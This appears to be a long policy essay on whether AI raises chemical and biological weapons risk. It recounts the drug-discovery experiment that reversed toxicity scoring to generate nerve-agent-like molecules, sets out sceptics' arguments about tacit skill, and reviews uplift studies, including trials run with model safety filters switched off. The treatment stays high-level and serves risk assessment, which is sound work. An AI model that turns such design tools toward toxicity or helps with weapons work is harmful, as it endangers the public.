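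The wider discussion that year may have mattered more for arms control. Since 2014, participants had shifted their attention from materials and equipment to information, automation and remote manufacturing. Export controls on equipment do little about cloud laboratories, which customers use remotely, and Mogl and Schmidt expected access to data to become more important. They did not think private attackers had suddenly become much more capable, and expected them to remain opportunistic and limited by materials, equipment, cost, tacit knowledge and the difficulty of spreading an agent.

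By 2022 the organizers thought AI had matured enough to influence a wide range of sciences. Brackmann and colleagues wrote that combining data from different sources was helping researchers turn digital ideas into physical things, including simple artificial cells and new molecules. Their article does not mention language models, understandably, since it was published less than three months before ChatGPT. The Cambridge horizon scans did not mention them either.

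Spiez Laboratory (2024) scheduled the sixth conference for 8–11 September 2024, immediately before a workshop for the laboratories in the UN's investigation network. The subject has widened since the early meetings. *Spiez CONVERGENCE* (Spiez Laboratory, March 2026) states that new technology might affect international export controls as well as the chemical and biological weapons treaties. It gives no date for a seventh conference.

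### The invitation to a drug company

The Spiez organizers asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small North Carolina company that looks for treatments for rare and infectious diseases, to speak about how somebody might misuse AI for drug discovery. Sean Ekins, its chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist there, had spent years working on software that predicts whether molecules will be poisonous, so that chemists can avoid toxic ones. They later admitted that they had never thought about misuse.

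Their software proposes new molecules and scores them, normally giving lower scores to those it predicts will be toxic. For the talk, they reversed the scoring to favour toxicity and directed the software towards substances resembling a known nerve agent. In less than six hours, it produced 40,000 candidates that met their threshold. These included several known chemical weapons and many unfamiliar molecules, some of which the software predicted would be more toxic than any publicly known agent.

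The two scientists then stopped. They did not use the computer to narrow down the list, and they did not make or test anything on the list. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, they wondered whether they had crossed an ethical line just by running the program.

They presented the work at Spiez in September 2021 and published a short commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London and Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez Laboratory were co-authors, Invernizzi in a personal capacity. Ekins recalls in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* that Spiez reviewed and approved the text before they submitted it. The team had already removed some details, and the editor and reviewers cut more.

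Officials responded quickly, which is unusual for an academic commentary. Ekins lists a discussion with the White House that same month, a call from the FBI, and a talk in June to the Australia Group, in which governments coordinate export controls on chemical and biological goods. He also lists an invitation to a workshop in The Hague run partly by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the CWC.

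### What the 40,000 molecules prove

The experiment showed that a company could turn a helpful design tool to a harmful purpose cheaply and in one night. The underlying software resembled open-source programs, so the risk extended well beyond one firm. The experiment also showed that experienced, well-intentioned people could work for years on predicting toxicity without considering how others might misuse the predictions.

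The experiment did not show that anyone could make a new weapon. A prediction of toxicity may be wrong, and the molecule may be unstable, as Sundaram has pointed out, or very hard to make. The software did rediscover known weapons, which suggests that it was searching in the right area, but this is weak evidence about any particular new molecule. Somebody would still have to make the substance in quantity without being killed by it, and then deliver it to a victim.

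The list of 40,000 candidates is less impressive than it sounds, because a chemist who made and tested one a week would need nearly 770 years to work through it. Better predictions would shorten the list, and AI has improved a great deal since 2021, but the company did not try to find out how many of its candidates matched its predictions.

A second doubt is whether an attacker would want a new chemical at all. In *A different shade of grey* (2022), a reply to the commentary, von Csefalvay called the fear unreasonable, "as if we didn't already have enough of them". Brackmann and colleagues call the demonstration a wake-up call, but similarly note that methods for making the older agents are known and would be easier to use than a new approach. This judgement carries some weight because Invernizzi co-wrote both their article and the commentary, and so had reason to present the result as important.

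The demonstration did not measure how much the software would help an attacker, and for most attackers it might add nothing. A government or an assassin might have more use for an unfamiliar substance. Using one as a weapon would be just as illegal, since the CWC covers toxic chemicals generally, but the treaty's routine verification relies on lists of particular chemicals.

### How a chemical result became evidence about biology

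The commentary made confusion likely by describing the work as a proof of concept for making "biochemical weapons", a term that could suggest weapons covered by either treaty. Tech Brew's *Drug-discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022) used the correct term in its headline, but the article said the algorithms could easily be inverted to develop "bioweapons". Scientific American made the same mistake, describing the molecules correctly but then asking whether such software could lead to an actual biological weapon.

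Experts also discussed the result in relation to biology. In April 2022, a month after publication, Ekins was invited to a seminar at Rutgers University on the ethics of reducing catastrophic biological risks. In July 2024 Ekins gave a talk on the study at a US government seminar on chemical security, and the following month spoke to a committee of the US National Academies in a session on AI and biology.

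That committee's report, the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), helps explain why biologists kept returning to a chemical study. Its chapter on biological design says there is "a distinct lack of empirical data" on the biosecurity risks of AI-enabled biological tools, and then discusses the drug-discovery work. People wanted an example of a scientific design tool that somebody had deliberately directed toward a harmful purpose, and for some time the drug-discovery study was the best-known one.

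Part of the inference from chemistry to biology is sound. If a tool can recognise a harmful property so that users can avoid it, somebody may be able to use it to find that property instead. This could apply to a biological model that predicts which changes would make a virus more dangerous. The overlap is closest for toxins, because they are poisonous chemicals produced by living things, and both the chemical and biological weapons treaties cover them.

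The 2022 result does not show that AI can design a dangerous germ. The company's software predicted the toxicity of single small molecules, and it had plenty of public data to learn from. The harm a virus does depends on many genes working together inside a host, and on whether the virus can survive and spread. A biological version of the experiment would matter more if it succeeded, because a working germ can multiply and could do far more damage than a chemical, but the 2022 result is not evidence of how likely that success is. Researchers have since tested AI on biological tasks directly, and those experiments are better evidence.

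Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies past weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American that things that seem possible in theory have repeatedly proved impossible in practice. She thought it might be premature to regulate such software before anyone had shown that it could readily help make a weapon. This is a fair objection to strict licensing, but it has less force against the less burdensome measures that Ekins and his co-authors proposed, such as training scientists to recognise misuse, keeping a person involved in the process and making users of the riskiest tools apply for access.

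### Early warning without the power to act

The conference can only inform people. It cannot change a treaty, bind companies or make delegations read its report. Within those limits, it has two strengths.

The Spiez conferences return to the same technologies, so later assessments can correct earlier ones. Early participants worried that 3D printers would let people make export-controlled equipment themselves. By 2018, Mogl and Schmidt thought consumers were unlikely to get printers that could make corrosion-resistant parts any time soon, and by 2022, Brackmann and colleagues reported that the technology had not developed as people had feared.

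The invitation to speak also has an effect, because speakers often start thinking about misuse while they prepare their talks, as Ekins and Urbina did. Brackmann and colleagues conclude that bad intentions are often less of a problem in research than scientists' failure to notice that their work could be misused. This is plausible for the people who come to Spiez, who presumably don't intend harm, but it offers little insight into people who do.

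It is hard to tell how much the warnings have changed policy. OPCW head Fernando Arias opened the 2022 conference, and two years later the OPCW and Morocco held what the OPCW (2024) calls the first global conference on AI and the CWC. The Spiez conferences may have contributed to the OPCW's interest in AI, but by then ChatGPT had put AI on the agenda of almost every international body. In *Keeping Pace with Advances in AI and Converging Technologies*, Ghionis and Lele (2024) told CWC members that AI had captured attention and created anxieties that year, and grouped it with 3D printing and nanotechnology.

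Warning people in this way also carries a risk. The drug company produced a list of possible weapons to show that it could, and a very large audience learned from the publicity that the idea worked on a computer. Ekins has since asked whether the paper should have been published at all, and now recommends weighing the benefits and risks before starting such work. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had recommended much the same in 2019. Publication was probably justified, because the paper left out the details and the attention led to useful conversations with governments. A demonstration with a biological model would need a stricter review beforehand, because a mistake could do more harm.

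The conference's larger weakness is that it will only ever invite a few companies. Experts at Spiez called for safeguards on AI in 2018, yet a company that designed molecules with AI had still not considered misuse when it was invited about two years later. A research funder, by contrast, could ask every applicant the Spiez question, "What harm could your research do?"

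## Why some British and European scholars doubt the AI bioweapons threat

Filippa Lentzos of King's College London co-wrote the 2022 paper on the drug company's software, but she has also argued for more than a decade that people exaggerate how easily new technology leads to biological weapons. Other doubters work at the University of Sussex, and several of the arguments come from American scholars who study past weapons programmes. Hardly any of them think AI poses no danger. They make four claims, and a reader could accept some and reject others:

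1. A lack of information was never the main thing stopping attackers.
2. Terrorists have seldom wanted biological weapons.
3. Governments start weapons programmes for military and political reasons, not because technology makes them possible.
4. Alarm does harm of its own, by drawing money and attention away from other dangers.

### Skill as the real obstacle

The first claim is older than chatbots. In the early 2010s the worry was synthetic biology, which aims to make living things easier to engineer. Its promoters predicted that almost anybody would be able to do it, and security experts pointed out that "anybody" included terrorists. Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014), in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, disputed the prediction. The three King's researchers had spent years at scientific and security meetings, where they kept hearing five "myths":

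- Synthetic biology is removing the need for skill.
- Amateur biologists could provide terrorists with knowledge and tools.
- Cheap made-to-order DNA makes it easy to create dangerous germs.
- Scientists could design radically new germs.
- Terrorists want biological weapons in order to kill very large numbers of people.

By "myth" they meant a misleading assumption, not a plain falsehood, and they did not deny that there was a threat.

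Their main objection was that these myths leave out tacit knowledge, which they divided into three kinds. The first could be written down, but nobody has done so. The second is physical, such as a feel for handling a pipette. The third is spread across teams whose members know different things and solve problems together.

Students in the iGEM competition repeated failed experiments many times, even with professors guiding them. One gave up laboratory work after a few weeks for lack of time to learn the basics. Amateurs in Manchester found that the hardest part of a routine test was loading the samples, a technique that had taken their more experienced colleagues weeks to learn. Even professionals depend on such skills. When an American team built a virus from synthetic DNA in 2002, one crucial step required a skill that the published method did not mention.

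Hobbyists and students are an imperfect guide to a determined attacker, who may have more time and money. But participants at a King's workshop made a good general comparison with aircraft. Manufacturers build planes from standard parts, but this has not enabled members of the public to build an airliner.

Ten years later, Lentzos applied the argument to AI with Jez Littlewood, Hailey Wingo and Alberto Muti in *Apathy and hyperbole cloud the real risks of AI bioweapons* (2024). They wrote the article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists with sponsorship from the US State Department. They argued that anyone with above-average search skills could already find most of what a chatbot offers. Unlike nuclear material, they wrote, living organisms change unpredictably as people grow and handle them, so making a biological weapon takes a long process of trial and error, and skill is a bigger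 barrier than getting the material. They concluded that AI as it then existed was unlikely to increase the use of biological weapons over the next few years.

The most direct reply is a RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), which argues that safety assessments relying on tacit knowledge create a false sense of security. It cites a Norwegian ultranationalist who did complicated chemistry to make an explosive. Brent and McKelvey also questioned three AI models from 2024 about a demanding virology laboratory task and judged the guidance accurate. They think a model can put into words what makes such a project succeed.

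Sceptics dispute both examples, arguing that the Norwegian case is weaker evidence about living organisms because an explosive does not mutate, and that accurate instructions do not guarantee a successful experiment. After a trial in which novices attempted real laboratory work, both the group with chatbots and the group without rated YouTube the most helpful source. *Reasons to be pessimistic and optimistic*, an essay on the EA Forum, concludes from this that "the hands are still the hard part".

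I think the first claim was stronger in 2014 than it is now. A chatbot that troubleshoots experiments, as Rose described to the Lords, can pass on much of the unwritten knowledge and may replace some of a team's specialists. It still cannot supply manual skill, as Sandbrink pointed out.

The King's researchers accepted in *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* (Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos, 2014) that if engineering ever removed the need for tacit knowledge, outsiders could use biology more easily and the threat would grow. They doubted that synthetic biology was close to doing this. Their argument leaves open whether AI agents and laboratory robots are now doing it.

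### What a 2024 review of the evidence found

In December 2024, Aidan Peppin and 12 colleagues published *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a literature review that supported the first claim. They looked for evidence that chatbots or AI-enabled biological tools made an attack more likely, and concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk. They warned against dismissing possible risks from later models.

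The review's evidence on chatbots came mainly from four studies in which people used them to gather information or plan an attack. One was the student exercise that Sandbrink had criticised for having no comparison group. RAND, OpenAI and Anthropic carried out the other three.

| Study | Participants | Compared with the internet alone? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student exercise, 2023 | 9–12 | No | Potential uplift |
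| RAND, 2024 | 45 | Yes | No statistically significant uplift |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 100 | Yes | No statistically significant uplift |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Not stated | Yes | Minor uplift, significance unclear |

This was weak evidence for either side. The same outside firm, Gryphon Scientific, had been involved in three of the four studies, and none of them tested laboratory work. A finding of "no significant uplift" also did not rule out a real effect, because a small study can miss one. If a chatbot doubled people's chance of success from 20 to 40 per cent, a trial with 25 people in each group would fail to find a statistically significant difference about two times in three.

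Peppin and colleagues argued that the predictions of biological tools often disappointed scientists when tested in the lab. They expected progress to be slow and uneven because the data needed to train better tools were expensive and often belonged to companies. They thought the risk came mainly from states and other sophisticated users.

Four of the 13 authors worked for AI companies, three at Cohere and one at Mistral AI. Both companies develop language models, so they had a commercial interest in how governments regulate such models. The other authors came from universities and from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. The authors thanked Richard Moulange, who takes the threat much more seriously, for commenting on the paper. The company ties do not change the results in the table, which other people had already published.

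Several of the review's points are now out of date. OpenAI's study had found no significant uplift, but the company changed its assessment within months. *How to solve AI biosecurity*, another EA Forum essay, points out that by April 2025 OpenAI thought its models were approaching the point where they could substantially increase the likelihood of bioterrorism. OpenAI was assessing its own products, but its conclusion went against its commercial interest.

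Peppin and colleagues also knew of no public experiments on the risk from AI that directs automated laboratories. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks announced that GPT-5 had designed and run 36,000 biological experiments, according to Asia Times' *Humanity isn't ready for AI's biological threat*. Those experiments make it harder to treat AI-run laboratory work as speculation, though they did not test misuse. The review's unfavorable assessment of design tools is also less convincing now that scientists have used one to design working viruses that infect bacteria.

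Peppin and colleagues' advice on method has held up better and is still sensible. They wanted researchers to compare AI with the internet, and to study the whole path from intention to release instead of only the information stage.

### Why terrorists have seldom tried

Jefferson and colleagues counted only three confirmed terrorist attempts to use biological agents against people up to 2014. In 1984 a cult in Oregon contaminated restaurant salad bars to keep voters away from an election. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried repeatedly but caused no disease. In 2001 anthrax letters in the United States infected at least 22 people and killed five. Cross and Carus wrote in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (2025) that they knew of no biological attack since then.

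One explanation is that terrorists choose weapons much as armies do. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* points out that for almost any goal, a bomb, a gun or a cyberattack is cheaper, quicker and more predictable. A contagious disease may also infect the attacker's own side.

A German case from 2018 shows that someone can have the motive and the instructions and still be far from having a weapon. Marc-Michael Blum, a former head of the laboratory at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), describes it in SIPRI's *Compendium on artificial intelligence, non-proliferation and disarmament* (2025). A supporter of Islamic State with no laboratory experience made a small amount of a plant toxin, following advice from contacts on a messaging service. The police arrested him before he could use it. Blum doubts that much of the toxin would have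 survived the way the man planned to spread it.

Blum accepts that a chatbot could in principle have given the man similar instructions, so the case also supports the view that AI poses a threat. The man had no training but got through some of the early stages of making a weapon with remote help, and better help might have taken him further.

A second weakness of the record is that it mixes up what attackers wanted with what they achieved. Jefferson and colleagues describe all three historical cases as small attacks meant to cause panic and disruption. That fits the Oregon cult but seems wrong for Aum Shinrikyo, whose biological attacks caused no casualties because they failed, not because the cult had modest aims. By Jefferson and colleagues' own account, Aum had a well-equipped laboratory and sprayed bacteria from the roof of an eight-storey building in Tokyo.

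This matters for the best reply to the second claim. Attacks may have been rare because few people have had both the wish to cause mass death and the skill to do it. According to Transformer, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that AI could give that skill to people who already have the motive. If so, the rarity of past attacks is a poor guide to future risk.

A short record also rules out little. Even if the chance of an attack were 12 per cent every year, the chance of seeing none for 24 years would be about one in 20. The quiet period since 2001 is good evidence that attacks are not frequent. But the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) worries that a very rare attack might be catastrophic, and the quiet period is little evidence against that.

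Cross and Carus answer that only an apocalyptic group would have a reason to start a pandemic, and that exhaustive searches have found no such groups today. Sceptics could add that AI also helps people with cyberattacks and other alternatives, so it may not make biology more attractive by comparison. I find these arguments persuasive about organized groups, which have aims and members to protect, but less so about a single disturbed person, who is harder to find and may not weigh up the alternatives.

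### Why governments start weapons programmes

Glenn Cross and Seth Carus are American, but their paper makes the fullest recent case for the third claim. They criticise "technological determinism", the belief that once a weapon becomes possible, somebody will build it. They think the history of biological weapons contradicts this, since biology has advanced enormously while the number of known state programmes has fallen.

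Cross and Carus estimate that only about two dozen countries have had organized biological weapons programmes since 1900, with no more than ten at once, in the late 1970s. In April 2025 the US government said that Russia and North Korea had offensive programmes and raised concerns about Iran and China. Most past programmes had fewer than 100 staff and never produced an effective weapon. Only the United States and the Soviet Union are known to have developed the means to spread biological agents on a large scale. Japan's attacks on China during the Second World War are the only large-scale use of these weapons.

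Cross and Carus conclude that governments mostly lost interest because the weapons were not very useful. They give this more weight than the moral taboo, since it is easy to renounce a weapon that nobody wants. They also see little prospect of an arms race, for three reasons:

- In past arms races, governments could see and count their rivals' ships or missiles. Biological programmes are secret and look like ordinary research, so a government cannot tell whether it is ahead or behind.
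- A weapon deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it. A state that announced a biological arsenal would be admitting to a breach of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC).
- Russia has spent about a decade accusing the United States and others of running secret programmes, and there is no sign that any country has started one in response.

Most governments did not believe the accusations in the Russian example, so we can infer little from their calm about how they would react to a programme they thought was real.

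A more basic reply, from Sandbrink, is that states might regain interest in the weapons if AI made them more predictable. The sceptics' own colleagues take this possibility seriously. In *Statement by the Harvard Sussex Program*, Ghionis (2025) urged members of the Chemical Weapons Convention to examine how AI might change what chemical weapons seem to offer, including speed, precision and deniability. The same question applies to biology, since a government could start a programme because it believed AI had made biological weapons useful, even if it was wrong.

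Cross and Carus's history gives some support to this. They describe scientific advisers in several countries who pressed for programmes because they saw that biological agents could in theory become weapons, though they had only vague ideas of how the military would use them. Politics and bureaucracy still decided the outcome, but discussion of the programmes began because the weapons seemed technically possible.

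Secret programmes are also hard to count. Cross and Carus acknowledge that Western intelligence services badly underestimated the Soviet programme and seem to have had no idea of the scale of Japan's. The low number today could partly reflect programmes that nobody has found.

These scholars argue that a deliberate pandemic would serve no state's interests, and that COVID-19 has made this even clearer. They expect some governments to be interested in biological weapons for assassination, sabotage and covert attacks on an enemy's farming, which depend on deniability rather than mass casualties. In their view, officials should focus less on imagined arms races and more on the threat of small covert operations.

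I think Cross and Carus are largely right about why programmes begin. They say less about what AI could do for a government that has already decided to have one, as at least two have if the American assessment is correct. Nothing in the paper contradicts Moulange's concern about state programmes that have not yet matched the Soviet Union's.

### Does the alarm do harm?

The fourth claim is partly about the people who warn of the danger. Jefferson and colleagues noticed that promoters of synthetic biology and security experts both benefited from making the field sound powerful, because it brought investment to the promoters and attention and money to the security experts' own work. The King's researchers admitted that social scientists like themselves had a similar incentive to stress complexity.

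Scholars who doubt the threat have cited an estimate that the United States had spent more than $70 billion on civilian biodefence since 2001. In 2008 an American commission warned that terrorists would probably use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013, and that the weapon was more likely to be biological than nuclear. No known terrorist biological attack followed. The British government's similar forecast, that a successful CBRN attack was likely by 2030, may prove no more accurate.

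With AI, the concern is more about attention. Lentzos and colleagues describe how the small student exercise became a news story in *Science*, followed by a stream of reports and then warnings from political leaders, including at the Bletchley Park summit. They welcome the resulting money and initiatives, but fear that officials will lose sight of other risks. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists had itself contributed to the alarm about AI. Eight months earlier, its expert board warned in *A moment of historic danger* (2024) that AI's potential to help people misuse biology had become "far more apparent".

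Chemical weapons may be one of the neglected risks. Blum points out that attackers have used them far more often in recent years than biological ones, yet research on AI has concentrated on biology. OpenAI justified its focus on biology in 2024 by saying that biology had the lowest barriers to entry of any catastrophic CBRN risk, which Blum thinks is probably wrong.

In *AI-anxieties in the chemical and biological weapons prohibition regimes*, the Sussex researchers Ghionis, Hutton and colleagues (2023) tried to make the fears more precise by describing four "AI-anxieties", which they considered partly real and partly imagined. Many resembled older worries about other technologies, so the researchers recommended changing existing rules instead of building a new system.

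Joshua Moon and Alexander Ghionis have since continued this work with British Foreign Office funding. In the University of Sussex's *Calming the storm*, they report that concerns about AI among people in the field tended to be either very general or limited to very specific scenarios. Interviews with chemists, biologists, computer scientists and policy specialists helped them identify each person's specific worries, and they found that a significant amount of existing regulation could help with those worries. They are now running a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions over several rounds, to find out how well existing bodies would cope with particular scenarios.

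In one of their scenarios, AI could produce convincing false evidence about who had used a weapon, or whether anyone had used one at all. That could undermine an international investigation even if AI had played no part in making the weapon. This scenario gets little attention in the debate about chatbots, and an official who thinks only about novices and laboratory instructions would miss it.

The usual reply to the fourth claim is that failing to prepare for an attack could leave many people dead, which is worse than wasting some money on preparing for one that never comes. NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, developed with an international forum on AI and biology, warns that AI is raising the risk of a release that could cause a global catastrophe. Some precautions, such as disease surveillance, would also help against natural outbreaks.

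Sceptics accept the case for precautions. Jefferson and colleagues called it prudent to prepare for an attack, and Lentzos and colleagues criticised apathy as well as exaggeration. But they argue that a government guided by a vague fear of the worst case won't know which precautions to buy. It may pay for defences against an engineered super-germ when a cruder attack is more likely.

The evidence that alarm has diverted much money is fairly weak. Cross and Carus complain that some experts present biological weapons as an existential threat to win emergency measures, but they think these efforts have largely failed. War on the Rocks found that American military budgets for unconventional weapons did not match the concern in official strategies. If politicians mostly talk about the threat without funding a response, the alarm has probably diverted less money than its critics fear. It is more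 plausible that the alarm has diverted attention, because ministers and diplomats have limited time.

### Have the sceptics changed their minds?

Lentzos, Moon and Ghionis do not appear to have publicly changed their positions in 2026. Kathleen Vogel of Arizona State University, whose research on laboratory skill the King's group used in 2014, also remains doubtful. In *AI and bio-threat assessments*, written after July 2025, she argues that AI could become a concern for biological weapons development but considers that possibility distant. She expects AI to help search publications and other data for signs of illicit research, but not to help judge tacit knowledge, and she sees limits to how well it can infer intentions.

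Other specialists in Europe still hold similar views. For *Revolution or Evolution*, Zarka (2026) surveyed experts in Vienna about AI and weapons of mass destruction, and subtitled the chapter on biological weapons "New Efficiencies, Old Hurdles".

Lentzos is only partly a sceptic. She helped publicise the drug-software experiment in 2022, two years before criticising the hype about AI, and according to her King's College London profile she chairs a World Health Organization group on the responsible use of the life sciences. In 2024 she and her co-authors called for a structured assessment of AI's risks to replace the competing headlines. They suggested that governments, independent experts or a scientific advisory body under the BWC could carry it out.

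## Does AI remove the practical obstacles to biological weapons?

AI has made biological instructions much easier to find and understand, but nobody has yet shown that it enables untrained people to complete the laboratory work. On written tests, novices with a chatbot score several times higher than novices with only the internet. In the largest laboratory trial, very few participants in either group finished the main tasks, though the trial used models from mid-2025, which are now well out of date. No published laboratory trial seems to have tested partly trained people, the group Moulange worries about most.

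### Early planning exercises

The 2024 studies by RAND and OpenAI found no statistically significant uplift, but neither involved laboratory work. In RAND's exercise, groups planned imaginary attacks. Compared with groups that had only the internet, those with one of the two chatbots did slightly worse and those with the other did slightly better. The chatbots were public versions that sometimes refused to help, so the exercise tested their safeguards as well as their knowledge.

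OpenAI avoided that problem by giving its participants a research version of GPT-4 with fewer restrictions. On a 10-point scale, the model raised the accuracy of answers by 0.88 points among people with doctorates and by 0.25 points among students. Only about 25 people in each group used the model, so the difference could easily be chance and is weak evidence that trained attackers would benefit more.

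Both studies are now mainly of historical interest, because models have improved so much since.

### Models against experts

In spring 2025 SecureBio, an American non-profit that works on pandemic risk, introduced the Virology Capabilities Test. Its questions are about how to fix failed experiments, and they are hard even for virologists with internet access. Transformer reports that OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94 per cent of the experts. SecureBio's Jasper Götting suggests that people may call this knowledge tacit only because they need years of experience to connect so many separate facts, while a language model can hold them all at once.

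*Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary on Brent and McKelvey's RAND paper, points out that by that paper's definition, knowledge stops being tacit as soon as somebody puts it into words. A written test therefore cannot measure tacit knowledge. A high score suggests that less of a virologist's skill was tacit than people had assumed, but it does not show how much of the remaining skill is manual.

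The British government's own tests support the same conclusion. The UK AI Security Institute gave models more than 280 open-ended biology questions for its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38 per cent, while the best models scored up to about 61 per cent. On biology troubleshooting, the experts scored 44 per cent and the best models about 83 per cent.

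In mid-2025, models also beat experts for the first time on questions that included photographs, such as one of a dish that might be contaminated. Rose had described this kind of help to the Lords a year earlier. AISI uses other language models to mark many of the answers and is still working on how to check their marking.

SecureBio has also compared AI agents with biologists on practical computer tasks, in *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*. The biologists had doctorates, at least a year of molecular biology experience and two years of coding experience. The agents matched or beat them where the procedure was well documented, but performed less consistently where the task needed biological creativity. SecureBio concludes that AI is making certain technical steps accessible to more people, which is a narrower claim than saying it makes the whole process of producing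 a weapon accessible.

Those who take the threat seriously infer that anyone with an AI subscription now has an expert adviser. Sceptics reply that an expert wrote the questions and included the details that mattered, whereas a beginner whose cells have died may not know which details to mention.

### Novices at a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on ten digital tasks, with or without language models. The longest tasks took up to 13 hours. Adjusted for differences between people and tasks, accuracy was about 5 per cent with the internet alone and more than 17 per cent with a model. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the average score rose from 5 to 28 per cent. Novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken.

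Scale AI, which ran the study with SecureBio, kept it entirely digital to limit any harm. This precaution was sensible, but it meant the study measured only whether people could get the right answer on a screen.

AISI found something similar when it asked people without a scientific background to write a laboratory plan for recovering a virus. People with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan compared with people who had only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Because these are odds, the share of people who succeeded was less than 4.7 times as high. If, for illustration, 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, 54 per cent of the other group would have. AISI had trained scientists carry out some of the AI-written plans in a laboratory, and those plans worked, but this did not test whether people without training could carry them out.

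These effects are large and unlikely to be due to chance. They make it hard to argue that a chatbot offers a novice no more than a search engine does. They do not refute the sceptics' claim about skill, because none of the novices had to do laboratory work.

### AISI's plasmid and laboratory results

AISI also tested whether models could design plasmids, small circles of DNA that scientists use in genetic engineering. Models could find the necessary sequences in online databases even when the instructions didn't name them. They struggled to produce a complete design and made mistakes such as joining the pieces in the wrong order. Even so, AISI estimated that a job that took specialists weeks might take days with AI.

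In October 2026, EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) still gave the plasmid result as a reason for caution about the threat. But AISI's report covered models released up to October 2025, and AISI does not appear to have published a newer plasmid result. The result is poor evidence about 2026 models, particularly because the skill the earlier models lacked was putting several steps in order, and agents have become much better at that.

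AISI has said less about its laboratory work. It reports that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a language model, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. That link could have another explanation, since keen participants may have both asked more questions and worked harder. The published account gives no success rates and no results for a group without a model. AISI said it hoped to publish more of this research, and the figures would be valuable because few other organizations have any.

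### The 2026 laboratory trial

The best public evidence is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Active Site, an American research group, recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Both groups came to a well-equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025.

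All participants used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that stand in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The researchers gave them a goal for each task but no instructions, and let them try as often as they liked. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the filters that normally block dangerous requests were switched off. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

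Four people with AI models (5.2 per cent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6 per cent). These results differ sharply from the digital results.

| Task | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology test, on a computer (Zhang and colleagues) | 5% | 28% |
| Human pathogen test, on a computer (Zhang and colleagues) | 10% | 41% |
| Growing cells, in the laboratory (Hong and colleagues) | 55% | 69% |
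| All three core laboratory tasks (Hong and colleagues) | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The first two rows show average scores and the last two show the share of people who succeeded, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

The models did seem to help with individual tasks. The improvement in growing cells just missed statistical significance among all participants, but it was significant among those who attended nearly every session, where 80 per cent of people with models succeeded, against 62.5 per cent of those without. People with models also succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the group with models did better on 21. Pooling all the data, they estimated that a model makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no benefit.

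Models were least useful for assembling DNA, where they often gave participants the wrong sequences and materials. Participants with models asked for supplies sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Over the eight weeks, they came to see the models as less helpful, while participants without models became more convinced that having one would have helped them.

Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, but novices may do neither. That would explain why models score so well on tests that experts write, and it fits Moulange's argument about partly trained people. The participants may also have used the models badly, since four in ten never uploaded a picture, though the models could read them. But unlike AISI, Hong and colleagues found no sign that people who used the models more did better at growing cells, the one task with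 enough successes to check.

Sceptics can fairly cite the trial as the strongest support yet for their claim about skill. Outside experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27 per cent of people with models and 12 per cent of those without would finish. Both predictions were much too high. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* compares high scores on biology tests to memorizing a driver's manual, which is a poor guide to how somebody will drive.

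However, the trial does not show that chatbots make no difference. So few people finished that it had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The tasks left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which an attacker would also have to do, and nobody had to combine the tasks into one project. Half of the participants were studying biological subjects, so some of them were arguably not novices.

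The Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI companies, helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board, but did not control its design. In its July 2026 brief on agents, the Forum warned that AI might substantially lower the barriers to using advanced biological tools. The trial's findings and this warning could both be true, because the participants had chatbots, not agents that run such tools for them.

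The few earlier public studies of hands-on laboratory work were very small, short or both. At Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues studied about ten people with no laboratory experience (*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, 2025). They saw some signs that AI helped, but had too few participants for a statistically significant result. They suggested that watching people work with AI is useful for more than testing hypotheses.

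### What developers found in 2025 and 2026

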